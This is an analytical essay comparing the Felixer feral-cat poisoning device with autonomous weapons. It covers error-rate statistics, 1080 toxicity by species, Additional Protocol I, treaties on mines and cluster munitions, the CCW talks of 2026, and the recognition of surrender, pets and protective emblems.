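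Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who reported no complications to remember a simple formula often called the rule of three. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n. At that rate, a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. If each case has a probability f of going wrong, the chance that all n cases go right is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n.

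The two Felixer trials recorded a total of 542 human passes, so the limit is 3/542, or about 0.55 per cent, which is one wrong shot in 180 passes. Someone who walked past a machine twice a day would make 180 passes in three months and, at that error rate, would have a 63 per cent chance of being shot at least once. To show that the true rate was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 passes without an error.

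Even the 0.55 per cent holds only if the passes were independent and each had the same chance of an error, as Smith and colleagues state. The Felixer data do not fit these assumptions well. Read and colleagues mention in their acknowledgements that the machines recorded members of the team, so some of the 269 passes were probably repeated passes by the same few people. The devices also differed, because the 2017 machines were an earlier version and the makers upgraded the software 11 times during the Sturt trial.

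Other clean records have the same weakness. The 1,024 non-target passes that Moseby and colleagues recorded give a limit of 0.29 per cent if they were independent, but the limit for burrowing bettongs alone is 1.8 per cent. For the four zoo numbats, the limit is 0.4 per cent if their 793 passes are treated as independent and 53 per cent if each numbat is treated as a single test. The right limit is between these two figures, but the data are insufficient to determine it.

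The camera model ran for 601 trap nights in Sturt without an error. By the same rule, its true error rate could still be one every 200 nights, about twice the older models' rate.

For an adult walking upright, though, the limit of one in 180 is surely too pessimistic. Smith and colleagues recommend starting with an estimate based on how a test works, then updating it with the results. Their main estimate of the false-positive rate before Casey's test was one in 1,000, and the 13,000 clean results lowered it to one in 14,000. A low starting estimate is also reasonable for the beam-operated Felixer, because a standing adult breaks the upper beam, which blocks the shot. A small child on hands and knees might fit under that beam. The 542 passes are very little evidence about the risk to that child unless some of them were made by people crawling.

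### From a wrong decision to a death

A clean record also depends on how carefully people looked for harm, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns about drug trials. Felixers photograph whatever sets off their sensors, so researchers are unlikely to overlook a shot at the wrong animal. They could much more easily overlook a death, because a poisoned animal walks away before it dies.

A Felixer kills an animal only if the animal comes within range, the software classifies it as a target, the gel hits it, and it swallows a lethal dose. Most trials measure only the classification. Even the number of encounters is uncertain. Moseby and colleagues set up separate cameras facing their Felixers, and these recorded ten cat visits that the Felixers did not, apparently because the cats came close and then turned away. Including those visits lowers the share of cats that the machines fired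 at from 77 per cent to about 62 per cent.

The later steps are best documented for cats. In Sturt, the Felixers fired nine times at cats wearing satellite collars, and six of the cats died. In one of the other three cases a mechanical fault slowed the gel, and in another a software fault delayed the shot by 60 milliseconds. Multiplying the share of cat passes that led to a shot by the share of shots that killed gives a rough estimate of one death in every six passes, but nine shots are too few for a firm one.

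Pedler and colleagues also know of 24 cats that survived, out of the 190 fired at in the partly fenced zone. In 18 of those cases someone had not loaded enough cartridges, so the machine made a loud noise but released no gel. One male survived three firings. After the third, no camera recorded him for more than a year, until he turned up alive in February 2024. A fourth shot that May seems to have killed him.

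That cat shows the risk of counting an animal as dead because no camera has recorded it again, as Moseby and colleagues did for most of theirs. But their conclusion has further support. Their paddock was fenced, and at the end of the trial a professional shooter killed the 19 cats still inside, none of which matched a cat that a Felixer had fired at.

Nobody has followed native animals in this way after a wrong shot. Researchers instead estimate the harm from how much 1080 each species tolerates. Read and colleagues and Rickards and colleagues list the dose per kilogram that kills half the animals of a species. Dividing the 8 milligrams in a current cartridge by that dose gives the body weight at which one full cartridge is as likely as not to kill:

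| Species | Dose that kills half (mg per kg) | Weight at which one cartridge is that dose |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 0.29 | 28 kg |
| Tammar wallaby | 0.30 | 27 kg |
| Cat | 0.40 | 20 kg |
| Common wombat | 1.5 | 5 kg |
| Person | 2.0 | 4 kg |
| Red kangaroo | 3.2 | 2.5 kg |
| Tasmanian devil | 4.2 | 2 kg |

Lighter animals are more likely to die. A typical cat weighs about 4 kilograms, and a full cartridge holds several times the dose needed to kill it. It would take ten cartridges to kill a female red kangaroo, which weighs about 25 kilograms, so Pedler and colleagues think their wrong shots did little or no harm.

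Tolerance of the poison does not protect every native animal. On these figures, a 6-kilogram tammar wallaby that licks off the whole dose is in as much danger as a cat, although some Western Australian tammars tolerate far more. Read and colleagues put the lethal dose for a tammar at a third of a cartridge, which may understate the risk, since their own weight and toxicity figures imply 0.15 of their older 12-milligram cartridge. An eastern grey kangaroo is about as sensitive as a tammar, and the Felixers in the Tasmanian study classified eastern greys as targets in three of 45 passes.

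Tasmanian devils show the opposite pattern, with a very high false-positive rate but a fairly low risk of death from a single shot. Even the smallest independent devils weigh about 2.5 kilograms, a little more than the weight in the table. Repeated doses could still kill an adult, but Rickards and colleagues saw only two of 38 recognisable wild devils more than once. They also warn that a non-lethal dose can cause seizures, stop a devil feeding and leave it unable to defend itself, usually for less than a day. How much gel a devil would lick off is unknown.

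The poison's properties also help protect people if the sensors fail. Skin absorbs 1080 poorly, and a person can wash the gel off. An 18-kilogram child would have to swallow the contents of four or five current cartridges to reach the dose in the table, and an adult would need about 19.

A person whom a weapon wrongly classifies as a target has much less protection than an animal wrongly sprayed by a Felixer, which may tolerate the poison or not swallow it. The munition may miss or fail to explode, a wall may shield the person, and surgeons save some of the wounded. But an explosion can also kill bystanders whom the weapon never classified, whereas a cartridge of gel normally doses one animal. The false-positive rate therefore overstates how many non-target animals a Felixer kills, and it can understate how many civilians an explosive weapon kills. Any dependable safeguard for the weapon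 has to work before impact, for example by giving someone time to call off the attack or by letting the munition divert in flight.

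## What does the law of war require a weapon to distinguish?

The law of war places the duty of distinction on people, so strictly speaking it does not require a weapon to distinguish anything. People must, however, use a weapon that they can aim at a lawful target and whose effects they can limit. No treaty sets a maximum false-positive rate for weapons, although Australia's pesticide regulator sets one for the Felixer.

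Most of the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states.

### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Under the basic rule in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Other articles define these categories.

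Article 50(1) treats nearly everyone outside the armed forces as a civilian, along with anyone whose status is in doubt. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and advises states on it, interprets this exception narrowly. In its view, soldiers may attack a farmer who is laying a roadside bomb, or who is on the way there or back, but not the same farmer at work in the fields the next morning. The United States gives less protection to people who repeatedly take part in hostilities.

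Combatants are also protected once they are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who has been captured, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. The protection extends to people whom the attacker "should" have recognised as out of the fight, so an attacker is not excused for failing to notice an obvious white flag.

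A feral cat remains a target whatever it does, but a person's status under the law of war can change in seconds, and the change may depend more on conduct or intention than on appearance. Whether a machine could recognise such a change is a separate problem.

Article 52(2) permits attacks only on objects that meet two conditions. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually qualifies by its nature, a mountain pass by its location, and a school by its use while troops are firing from it. "Purpose" means intended future use, as with a ferry that an army is about to convert into a troop carrier. Sparrow's decommissioned tank in a playground meets neither condition.

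Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The law accepts some civilian deaths as a side effect of attacking a military target, but Article 51(5) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

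Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall can't cancel or suspend the attack after launch, unless the weapon can abort it by itself.

### Which rules bind states outside the treaty

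By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Several of these countries are major makers of military drones.

Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally binding. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice counted distinction among the fundamental rules that all states must observe. A large study published by the ICRC in 2005 found that most of the rules above had become customary, and that most of them also apply in civil wars.

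| Article | Rule | Does it bind states outside the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Review the legality of new weapons | Disputed |
| 41 | Do not attack people who are hors de combat | Yes |
| 48 | Direct operations only at military objectives | Yes |
| 50(1) | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Disputed |
| 51(3) | Civilians lose protection while taking a direct part in hostilities | Yes, though states disagree about the details |
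| 51(4) | Do not make indiscriminate attacks | Yes |
| 52(2) | Attack only objects that meet the definition of a military objective | Yes, though the United States reads the definition more broadly |
| 57 | Verify targets, and cancel attacks on the wrong ones | Yes |

States disagree about what to do when it is doubtful whether a person is protected, and this matters most for a machine that works with probabilities. The United States has long denied that the treaty's wording is customary law, although since 2023 it has instructed commanders, in its military manual, to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Parties to the treaty also disagree. On ratifying it, the United Kingdom stated that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the commander's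 duty to protect troops.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

People who argue about autonomous weapons often confuse whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular attack with it was unlawful. A rifle is lawful because a soldier can aim it, but firing one blindly into a crowded market is an indiscriminate attack. The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War is a common example of a weapon that was indiscriminate by nature, because it could not reliably hit anything much smaller than a city.

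Few weapons are indiscriminate by nature, because a weapon passes this test if people can direct it properly in the conditions for which they intend it. If the Felixer were a weapon and Tasmanian devils were civilians, firing at devils in 23 per cent of their passes would make it very hard to use lawfully in Tasmania, but would not make it unlawful in the South Australian desert, where no devils live. Similarly, a ruling that an autonomous weapon is not indiscriminate by nature may rest on how it performs against warships in the open sea, and would settle very little about whether it could be used lawfully in a town.

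Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons without outside inspection and need not publish the results. A good review should find risks to civilians before a weapon is used, roughly as the photo-only trials in Tasmania found the risk to devils before the devices were armed.

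Autonomy makes it harder to separate the question of whether a weapon is lawful from the question of whether a particular attack with it is lawful. A soldier with a rifle can judge each target when firing, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance all the strikes it might make, and can do so only from evidence of how it behaves in similar places. The test results that a reviewer used to approve the weapon therefore also become evidence about whether a later attack was lawful.

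### Why a legal duty has no error rate

Article 57 is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a machine does not count as one of them in law. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, said in March 2026 that the law places obligations on states and individuals and none on machines, ThePrint reported. He also said that some governments want new rules because they think this leaves a gap in accountability.

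The duty concerns what people do, so a machine's error is not always a breach of the law. On the usual view, a commander who did everything feasible to verify a target, and reasonably believed it to be military, has not broken the rule of distinction if the person killed turns out to be a civilian. But a gunner who shells a town at random has made an indiscriminate attack even if the shells happen to kill only soldiers. A false-positive rate would count the commander's strike as an error and the gunner's as a success.

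The legal standards are also deliberately loose, using words such as "feasible", "doubt" and "excessive" that people have to apply to the facts of each case. An engineer, however, has to set the firing threshold as a number. If the software estimates a 90 per cent probability that a man is a fighter, Article 50 does not specify whether the remaining 10 per cent is enough doubt to treat him as a civilian. A sensible answer probably depends on how much time there is to check and what happens if nobody fires.

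Although the law sets no acceptable error rate for weapons, a weapon's error rate is evidence of whether people met their legal duty. A commander who knows that a weapon often mistakes farmers for fighters, and activates it among farmers anyway, can hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

### Mines that cannot tell who treads on them

States first dealt with anti-personnel mines by regulating where and for how long armies could use them. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, requires armies to fence, mark and monitor areas containing longer-lasting anti-personnel mines.

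The same protocol contains the closest thing in this field to a permitted error rate, for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of them may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. So states can agree on numerical limits for a weapon's failures. But these figures limit only how long a mine stays dangerous, and a mine that meets both can still kill anyone who steps on it in the first month.

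Many governments thought the 1996 rules were too weak, and in 1997 they agreed on a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. It defines them as mines designed to be exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", so the definition depends on what sets the mine off. The treaty allows a Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier detonates it by hand but bans it if a tripwire does, even if the explosive and the people in front of it are the same.

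Under this definition, the treaty would ban even a mine with a perfect sensor that exploded only for enemy combatants, because the presence of a person would set it off. The ban does not cover mines designed to be set off by vehicles, even if they cannot tell a tank from a school bus, but the general rules on indiscriminate attacks still apply to whoever lays them.

The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat they saw from Russia.

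### The exemption for sensor-fused munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) deals with weapons that scatter small bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area. It bans most of them but leaves out munitions that meet all of these technical criteria:

- The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
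- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it does not explode as intended.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell and the Franco-Swedish BONUS shell fit the exemption. Each releases two submunitions, which scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they fall and fire if they find one. Nobody approves the individual shot, so states have arguably already accepted a limited kind of autonomous targeting by treaty.

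But the criteria barely test target discrimination. Four of the five concern the number and weight of the submunitions and the danger from those that fail to explode. Only the third concerns targets, and it does not require the "single target object" to be military. A Felixer that sprayed a Tasmanian devil instead of a feral cat would still satisfy it. An inspector can check all five criteria by examining the munition and its design, without a field trial. This may have made them easier to negotiate, but it also means that a munition could meet them all and still select the wrong vehicle most of the time.

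### The experts' report of September 2026

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons yet. States have negotiated about them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

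Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before the group adopted it, the chair gave the interpretation that a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function, according to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting. By that test, COTSbot was already autonomous while researchers were approving each injection, as long as it could have injected without them.

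In explaining who has to choose the target, the chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation that personnel have picked out themselves, from a category of targets. If personnel give the weapon only a category, and it determines which objects in that category to attack, it remains an autonomous weapon. A ranger who arms a Felixer has chosen a category in this sense, feral cats, and the machine picks the individual animal.

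The wording may cover more than states intended. An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, while the final text requires only that they operate together. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the final wording could cover any sensor or computer in a military network that can feed data to a weapon. If so, states might have to review such equipment under Article 36 even though it is not a weapon. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

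Most of the other elements restate or elaborate existing duties. They affirm that the law of war applies, require human judgement and control, and set out precautions over a weapon's lifetime. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singled out one prohibition in the July draft as essential, a ban on using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. In the ICRC's view, this puts the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The draft also called for testing in realistic and varied environments and for targeting functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable", but it gave no figure for "adequately".

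The text became weaker in the last week. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), on 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things, because some states objected to "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked diluting existing duties. Austria regretted the loss. The chair also changed the requirement to ensure that people understand a system, so that it required ensuring only that they can understand it.

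States described other gaps when they met on 8 September to prepare for the Convention's Review Conference. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, France lists legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission, the technical details of testing, and how accountability would work in practice. Reviews of modified systems matter because a weapon whose software changed as often as the Felixer's did in Sturt could soon behave differently from the version a state had reviewed. The United States also wanted more time to discuss when a modification should lead to a new review.

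### What the ICRC and the states want

The ICRC wants a binding treaty with two limits that the experts' text lacks. One is a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any weapon set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is close to the mine ban's definition of an anti-personnel mine, and any weapon whose target profile represents a person. It would still allow autonomous weapons that attack tanks, although they would kill the crews. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

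Another proposed limit, which appeared in earlier drafts, would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. A machine could recognise the bus correctly and still destroy it after it had regained its protection. A warship's status is much less likely to change in this way. The rule would confine the machines to targets whose appearance is a fairly good guide to their legal status. The ICRC would also limit where and for how long people use the weapons.

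Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons can have humanitarian advantages, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States also opposed a new binding instrument when the experts met in March, according to ThePrint. In September the US delegation praised the agreed characterisation and asked for several more years of work on how existing rules apply, with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

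Turkey qualified its agreement further. According to the United Nations transcript, it joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new duties and do not require constant human control. As a state not party to Additional Protocol I, it also declined to accept the elements as settled customary law and opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. If other states take the same view, the report will be weak evidence of what the law already requires.

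Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama were among the states that wanted negotiations to begin. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, but still considered the result a solid basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar judgement. Switzerland was willing to combine binding rules with political commitments. By 4 September, Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the campaign against these weapons, had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the experts' text, 70 of them parties to the Convention. It had recorded 130 states as supporting a binding instrument at some point. A later tally, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*,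 covers the middle of the November Review Conference.

The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse their elements and decide how the work should continue, according to the United Nations transcript of the September meeting. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, but Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss would settle nothing. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to at most five days if the conference only renewed the old mandate. The Convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a binding text even if most others support it.

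Governments got around that obstacle for mines and cluster munitions by negotiating outside the Convention. The two resulting treaties set stronger rules, but the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. In September, Russia, India and South Korea warned against moving the talks on autonomous weapons elsewhere or creating rival sets of rules. South Africa, which wants a treaty, gave the same warning.

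## Is recognising a species the same task as recognising a lawful target?

Recognising a species is usually a different task from recognising a lawful target. An animal's species is visible in its body and movement and stays the same for life, whereas a person's status under the law of war depends partly on conduct and can change in seconds. The two tasks are most alike when the target is a warship, a radar or a tank and no civilians are nearby.

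Even a Felixer recognises species only indirectly, by shapes and movements that vary within a species. *Felixer™ Feral Cat Grooming Trap Study* (Bettink, Townsend and Durack, 2023) reports that in a photo-only trial around Dryandra in Western Australia, the machines classified eight lambs as targets, but no adult sheep and none of the passing kittens. Age does not change an animal's species, so misclassifying the lambs and kittens was an error of recognition, which better sensors or software could correct.

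Better recognition does not help when two things look alike and differ only in status. Suppose a Felixer recognises cats perfectly but cannot tell pets from feral cats, and one in five of the cats passing it is a pet. One in five of its shots will be at a pet. A weapon that recognised rifles perfectly would have the same problem in a town where a fifth of the people carrying rifles were civilians.

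### Same appearance, different status

Besides the armed civilian and the disused tank in a playground, Sparrow gives several examples of things that a sensor could confuse in this way:

| What the sensor detects | Lawful target | Protected, or no longer a threat |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign warship in enemy waters | An enemy ally's warship | A neutral country's warship passing through |
| Armed troops | Enemy soldiers | Neutral troops or peacekeepers |
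| A soldier lying still | A soldier waiting in ambush | An unconscious, badly wounded soldier |
| A warship afloat | A warship that can fight | A warship with its guns destroyed, or with every sailor busy keeping it afloat |

A soldier can often settle such cases with facts from outside the picture, such as which countries are neutral or why a tank might be in a playground. Sparrow says these judgements depend on context, often political context, and doubts that a computer could make them without human-level intelligence. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, agree that current software cannot capture what makes someone a civilian. They want a ban, but they warn other supporters against relying on this argument, because machines might one day acquire the equivalent of common sense.

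Software reasons much better now than it did when Sparrow wrote in 2016, but reasoning cannot always make up for missing facts. A weapon that detects only a ship's outline cannot determine from it whether the ship's government is neutral. Someone has to supply that information and update it if the government joins the war.

*The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (Winter, 2020) divides the abilities that distinction requires into observation, recognition, and judgement based on awareness of the situation. A Felixer needs only the first two, because the ranger who chose where to put it has already judged that any cat there should die.

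Conduct can also make someone a target even when their appearance suggests otherwise. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* about a little girl herding goats in Afghanistan, who circled Scharre's sniper team while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers chose not to target her, although Devitt thinks that a weapon programmed to kill might legally have done so. A machine that spared all children would have let her go without detecting what she was doing, while one that looked for people reporting positions by radio might have killed her. The soldiers understood what she was doing and still held their fire, so their decision involved more than classifying her correctly.

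### Recognising surrender

Sparrow suggests two ways for a machine to recognise surrender. Programmers could teach it what a white flag looks like, or states could agree that every combatant will carry a "surrender beacon" to switch on when they surrender. Neither would help an unconscious soldier who has lost touch with their unit and never had a chance to signal.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that critics ask too much of the machine. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so nobody has to guess what an enemy intends. Soldiers can signal surrender by laying down their arms and raising their hands, hoisting a white flag or calling out. A pilot can waggle the wings, and a ship's crew can lower its flag. Software can learn to detect such signals. According to reports that Wood cites, some South Korean sentry guns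 can already issue a spoken demand for surrender and recognise several signs of it.

This is a good answer for soldiers who can make the gesture where the machine can see it. Raised hands are a visible pattern, like a cat's gait, and a machine can detect either without a theory of mind. The answer is weaker for the wounded. Wood points out that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before shooting, so they have to spare some of the wounded whom a helicopter crew could not be expected to recognise as wounded. By the same reasoning, what the law requires of an autonomous weapon depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

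Taken alone, that reasoning would give armies an incentive to buy worse cameras. Wood partly deals with this by adding that a weapon's limitations do not excuse anyone. Commanders must take them into account, and they may rule out using the weapon on a particular mission. Wood also accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful, because armies may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. An autonomous weapon therefore needs at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, or its users must restrict it to attacks that cannot kill those already wounded, such as single strikes.

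Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may still be acceptable if its targets have only a short time between launch and impact in which they could surrender. Nobody requires an artillery shell to detect surrender, for example. But a weapon that searches an area for hours may find people who were fighting when the commander launched it and have since surrendered.

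Machines may have one advantage over soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, a prominent advocate of autonomous weapons, argues that engineers can design a robot to take more risk than a soldier would so that it can identify its target with more certainty. A frightened soldier might not wait to see whether a man reaching into his coat brings out a pistol or a white cloth, but a robot could. This advantage depends on the army's willingness to lose the robot, and it disappears if the weapon is a missile that has to hit something before its fuel runs out.

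### Pet cats and feral cats

The closest wildlife counterpart to the civilian with a rifle is the pet cat. Bettink and colleagues call cats feral when they live independently of humans in the wild. The word therefore describes how a cat lives, which its height and gait don't reveal. The distinction is even less clear on farms, where many landholders keep cats around their sheds to control rodents.

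In their field trial, Read and colleagues relied only on location, not sensors, to separate feral cats from pets. They kept the machines at least five kilometres from any house, and also put up warning signs for people. The distance rule depends on any cat that far out being feral. That is probably true nearly always, but neither the machine nor the rangers who checked its photographs could tell a lost pet from a feral cat.

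The rule also keeps Felixers away from many of the places with the most cats. Around Dryandra, some sites had more than ten individual cats, and Bettink and colleagues recommend putting Felixers near sheds, hay stores and water. Farm pets live in the same places, so distance cannot protect them from a Felixer placed there.

Bettink and colleagues therefore tried a different safeguard, in what they describe as the first field trial of Bluetooth blocking tags. A pet wears the tag on its collar, and the Felixer switches off for a minute whenever the tag is within 30 metres. Two pet cats wore tags on one property. The Felixer mistook them for feral cats and classified them as targets ten times, and the tags blocked it every time. Only the tags would have protected them from an armed machine.

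Ten successes out of ten is a small sample. Even if the ten passes were independent, a tag that failed one time in four would still have a more than 5 per cent chance of working all ten times. With only two cats, the passes were probably not independent. One cat also lost its collar, and the tag with it, during the trial. Bettink and colleagues strongly recommend that owners keep their cats in suitable enclosures, both because tags can go missing and for the sake of the cats and the local wildlife.

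The researchers also tested tags on dogs, including pugs, chihuahuas and labradors. But the Felixers never classified a dog as a target, with or without a tag, so those tests could not show whether a tag would have prevented a shot. In the earlier trial by Read and colleagues, a Felixer targeted a pug built much like a cat, which suggests that some dogs might need a tag.

The tags also protect any feral cat that follows a tagged pet past the Felixer, because the machine cannot fire at any animal during the minute it is switched off. On a farm with several tagged pets near the sheds, it could be off for much of the night.

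### Exclusion zones, signals and emblems

Armed forces use similar substitutes for recognition. The military equivalent of the five-kilometre rule is a "kill box", a defined area within which a weapon may attack. Sparrow thinks that confining autonomous weapons to such areas could greatly reduce the risk of attacks on the wrong targets, especially in the air, in space or underwater. He considers this more controversial on land, where it would depend on warning civilians to leave. Some will be too old or ill to go, or will come back for their animals, and they are still civilians if they stay. A weapon that treated everyone in the box as a fighter could attack them, just as a remote Felixer that treats every cat as feral could poison a lost pet.

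The blocking tag works like the identification-friend-or-foe systems on military aircraft, in which a transponder answers a coded radio query. A correct answer identifies a friend, but an aircraft that doesn't answer may be a friend with a broken transponder or an airliner without the military code. Similarly, the lack of a Bluetooth signal doesn't show that a cat is feral. The Felixer fires at an untagged cat because its users have chosen to treat untagged cats as targets.

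Protective emblems such as the red cross are a closer parallel, because they mark those whom all sides must spare, not only one side's own forces. In Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some might have expected more attacks on military ambulances because they were easier to identify, but that the opposite happened. In the 1970s, states added a flashing blue light for medical aircraft because nobody could see their red crosses at night. Some medical ships and aircraft also use radio signals.

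The ICRC is now developing a digital version of the emblem, a cryptographic signature that identifies the servers, networks and data of Red Cross organisations and of civilian and military medical services. ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* dates the technical work to 2020, and the organisation presented a prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026. The signature is meant to warn hackers in wartime, so it does not mark people or vehicles for a weapon's sensors. Testing will take several more years, according to Swissinfo, and states will have to amend the law of war to define the emblem.

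An emblem also differs from a blocking tag, which disables the machine. An emblem marks something as legally protected, and the protection depends on the attacker obeying the law. ICRC staff say that the physical emblems are not shields and the digital one is not a cybersecurity tool. Engineers could make an emblem work much more like a tag by programming a weapon to hold its fire whenever it detected one, but this would protect people only from armies that chose to install the software.

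The ICRC wants attackers to be able to check for the digital emblem without the owner noticing, just as a soldier can look at a red cross through binoculars without alerting the hospital. Otherwise an attacker might not check at all, for fear of revealing an operation. Electronic tags for civilians would create the opposite danger, because a hostile militia could also detect the tags and use them to find the civilians. The Felixer's Bluetooth tags for pet cats do not create this danger, because nobody uses the signals to hunt the cats.

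People can also misuse protective marks, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck, whereas a feral cat cannot take a pet's collar to get past a Felixer. A cryptographic signature should be harder to forge than a painted cross, but it proves who issued the mark, not that the marked server does only medical work. States therefore have to suppress misuse of the emblem, and the ICRC expects that duty to cover the digital version once it is part of the law.

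A more basic problem is that most civilians carry no mark, and the law of war does not require them to. It requires combatants to distinguish themselves, normally with uniforms, and reserves the protective emblems for special groups such as medical staff. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I treats an unmarked person as a civilian. Blocking tags reverse this presumption, because the machine treats every unmarked cat as a target and owners have to tag their cats to protect them. Using such tags for people would put the burden on the civilians the law is meant to protect. A civilian who had never heard of the tags, or whose tag had a flat battery, would be treated as a target.

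### Warships, radars and tanks

Those who think autonomous weapons can comply with the law can argue for restricting them to targets whose appearance is a good guide to their status, so that the machine does not have to recognise every civilian. Sparrow, who wants autonomous weapons banned, concedes much of this argument. He accepts that there are few civilian targets in anti-submarine warfare, and that military systems are fairly easy to tell from non-military ones in air-to-air combat or in attacks on artillery and air defences. Tanks and, to a lesser extent, warships have distinctive outlines, radar signatures and heat signatures. In 2016 he thought existing systems could already make these distinctions reliably, and might do so better than people. He concluded that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate.

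Wood describes the task in such cases as fairly simple object recognition. Some anti-radar missiles home in on the radio signals a radar emits, and some anti-missile systems select targets by their speed and heading. These cues suit a machine even better than a tank's outline does, because the sensor detects the conduct that makes the object dangerous. A missile racing towards a ship is attacking it, whereas a tank has the same outline whether it is advancing, abandoned or on display.

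Armed forces already use autonomous weapons in roughly this way. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that they use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent or excluded, and often with people supervising. But it warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on locations and targets.

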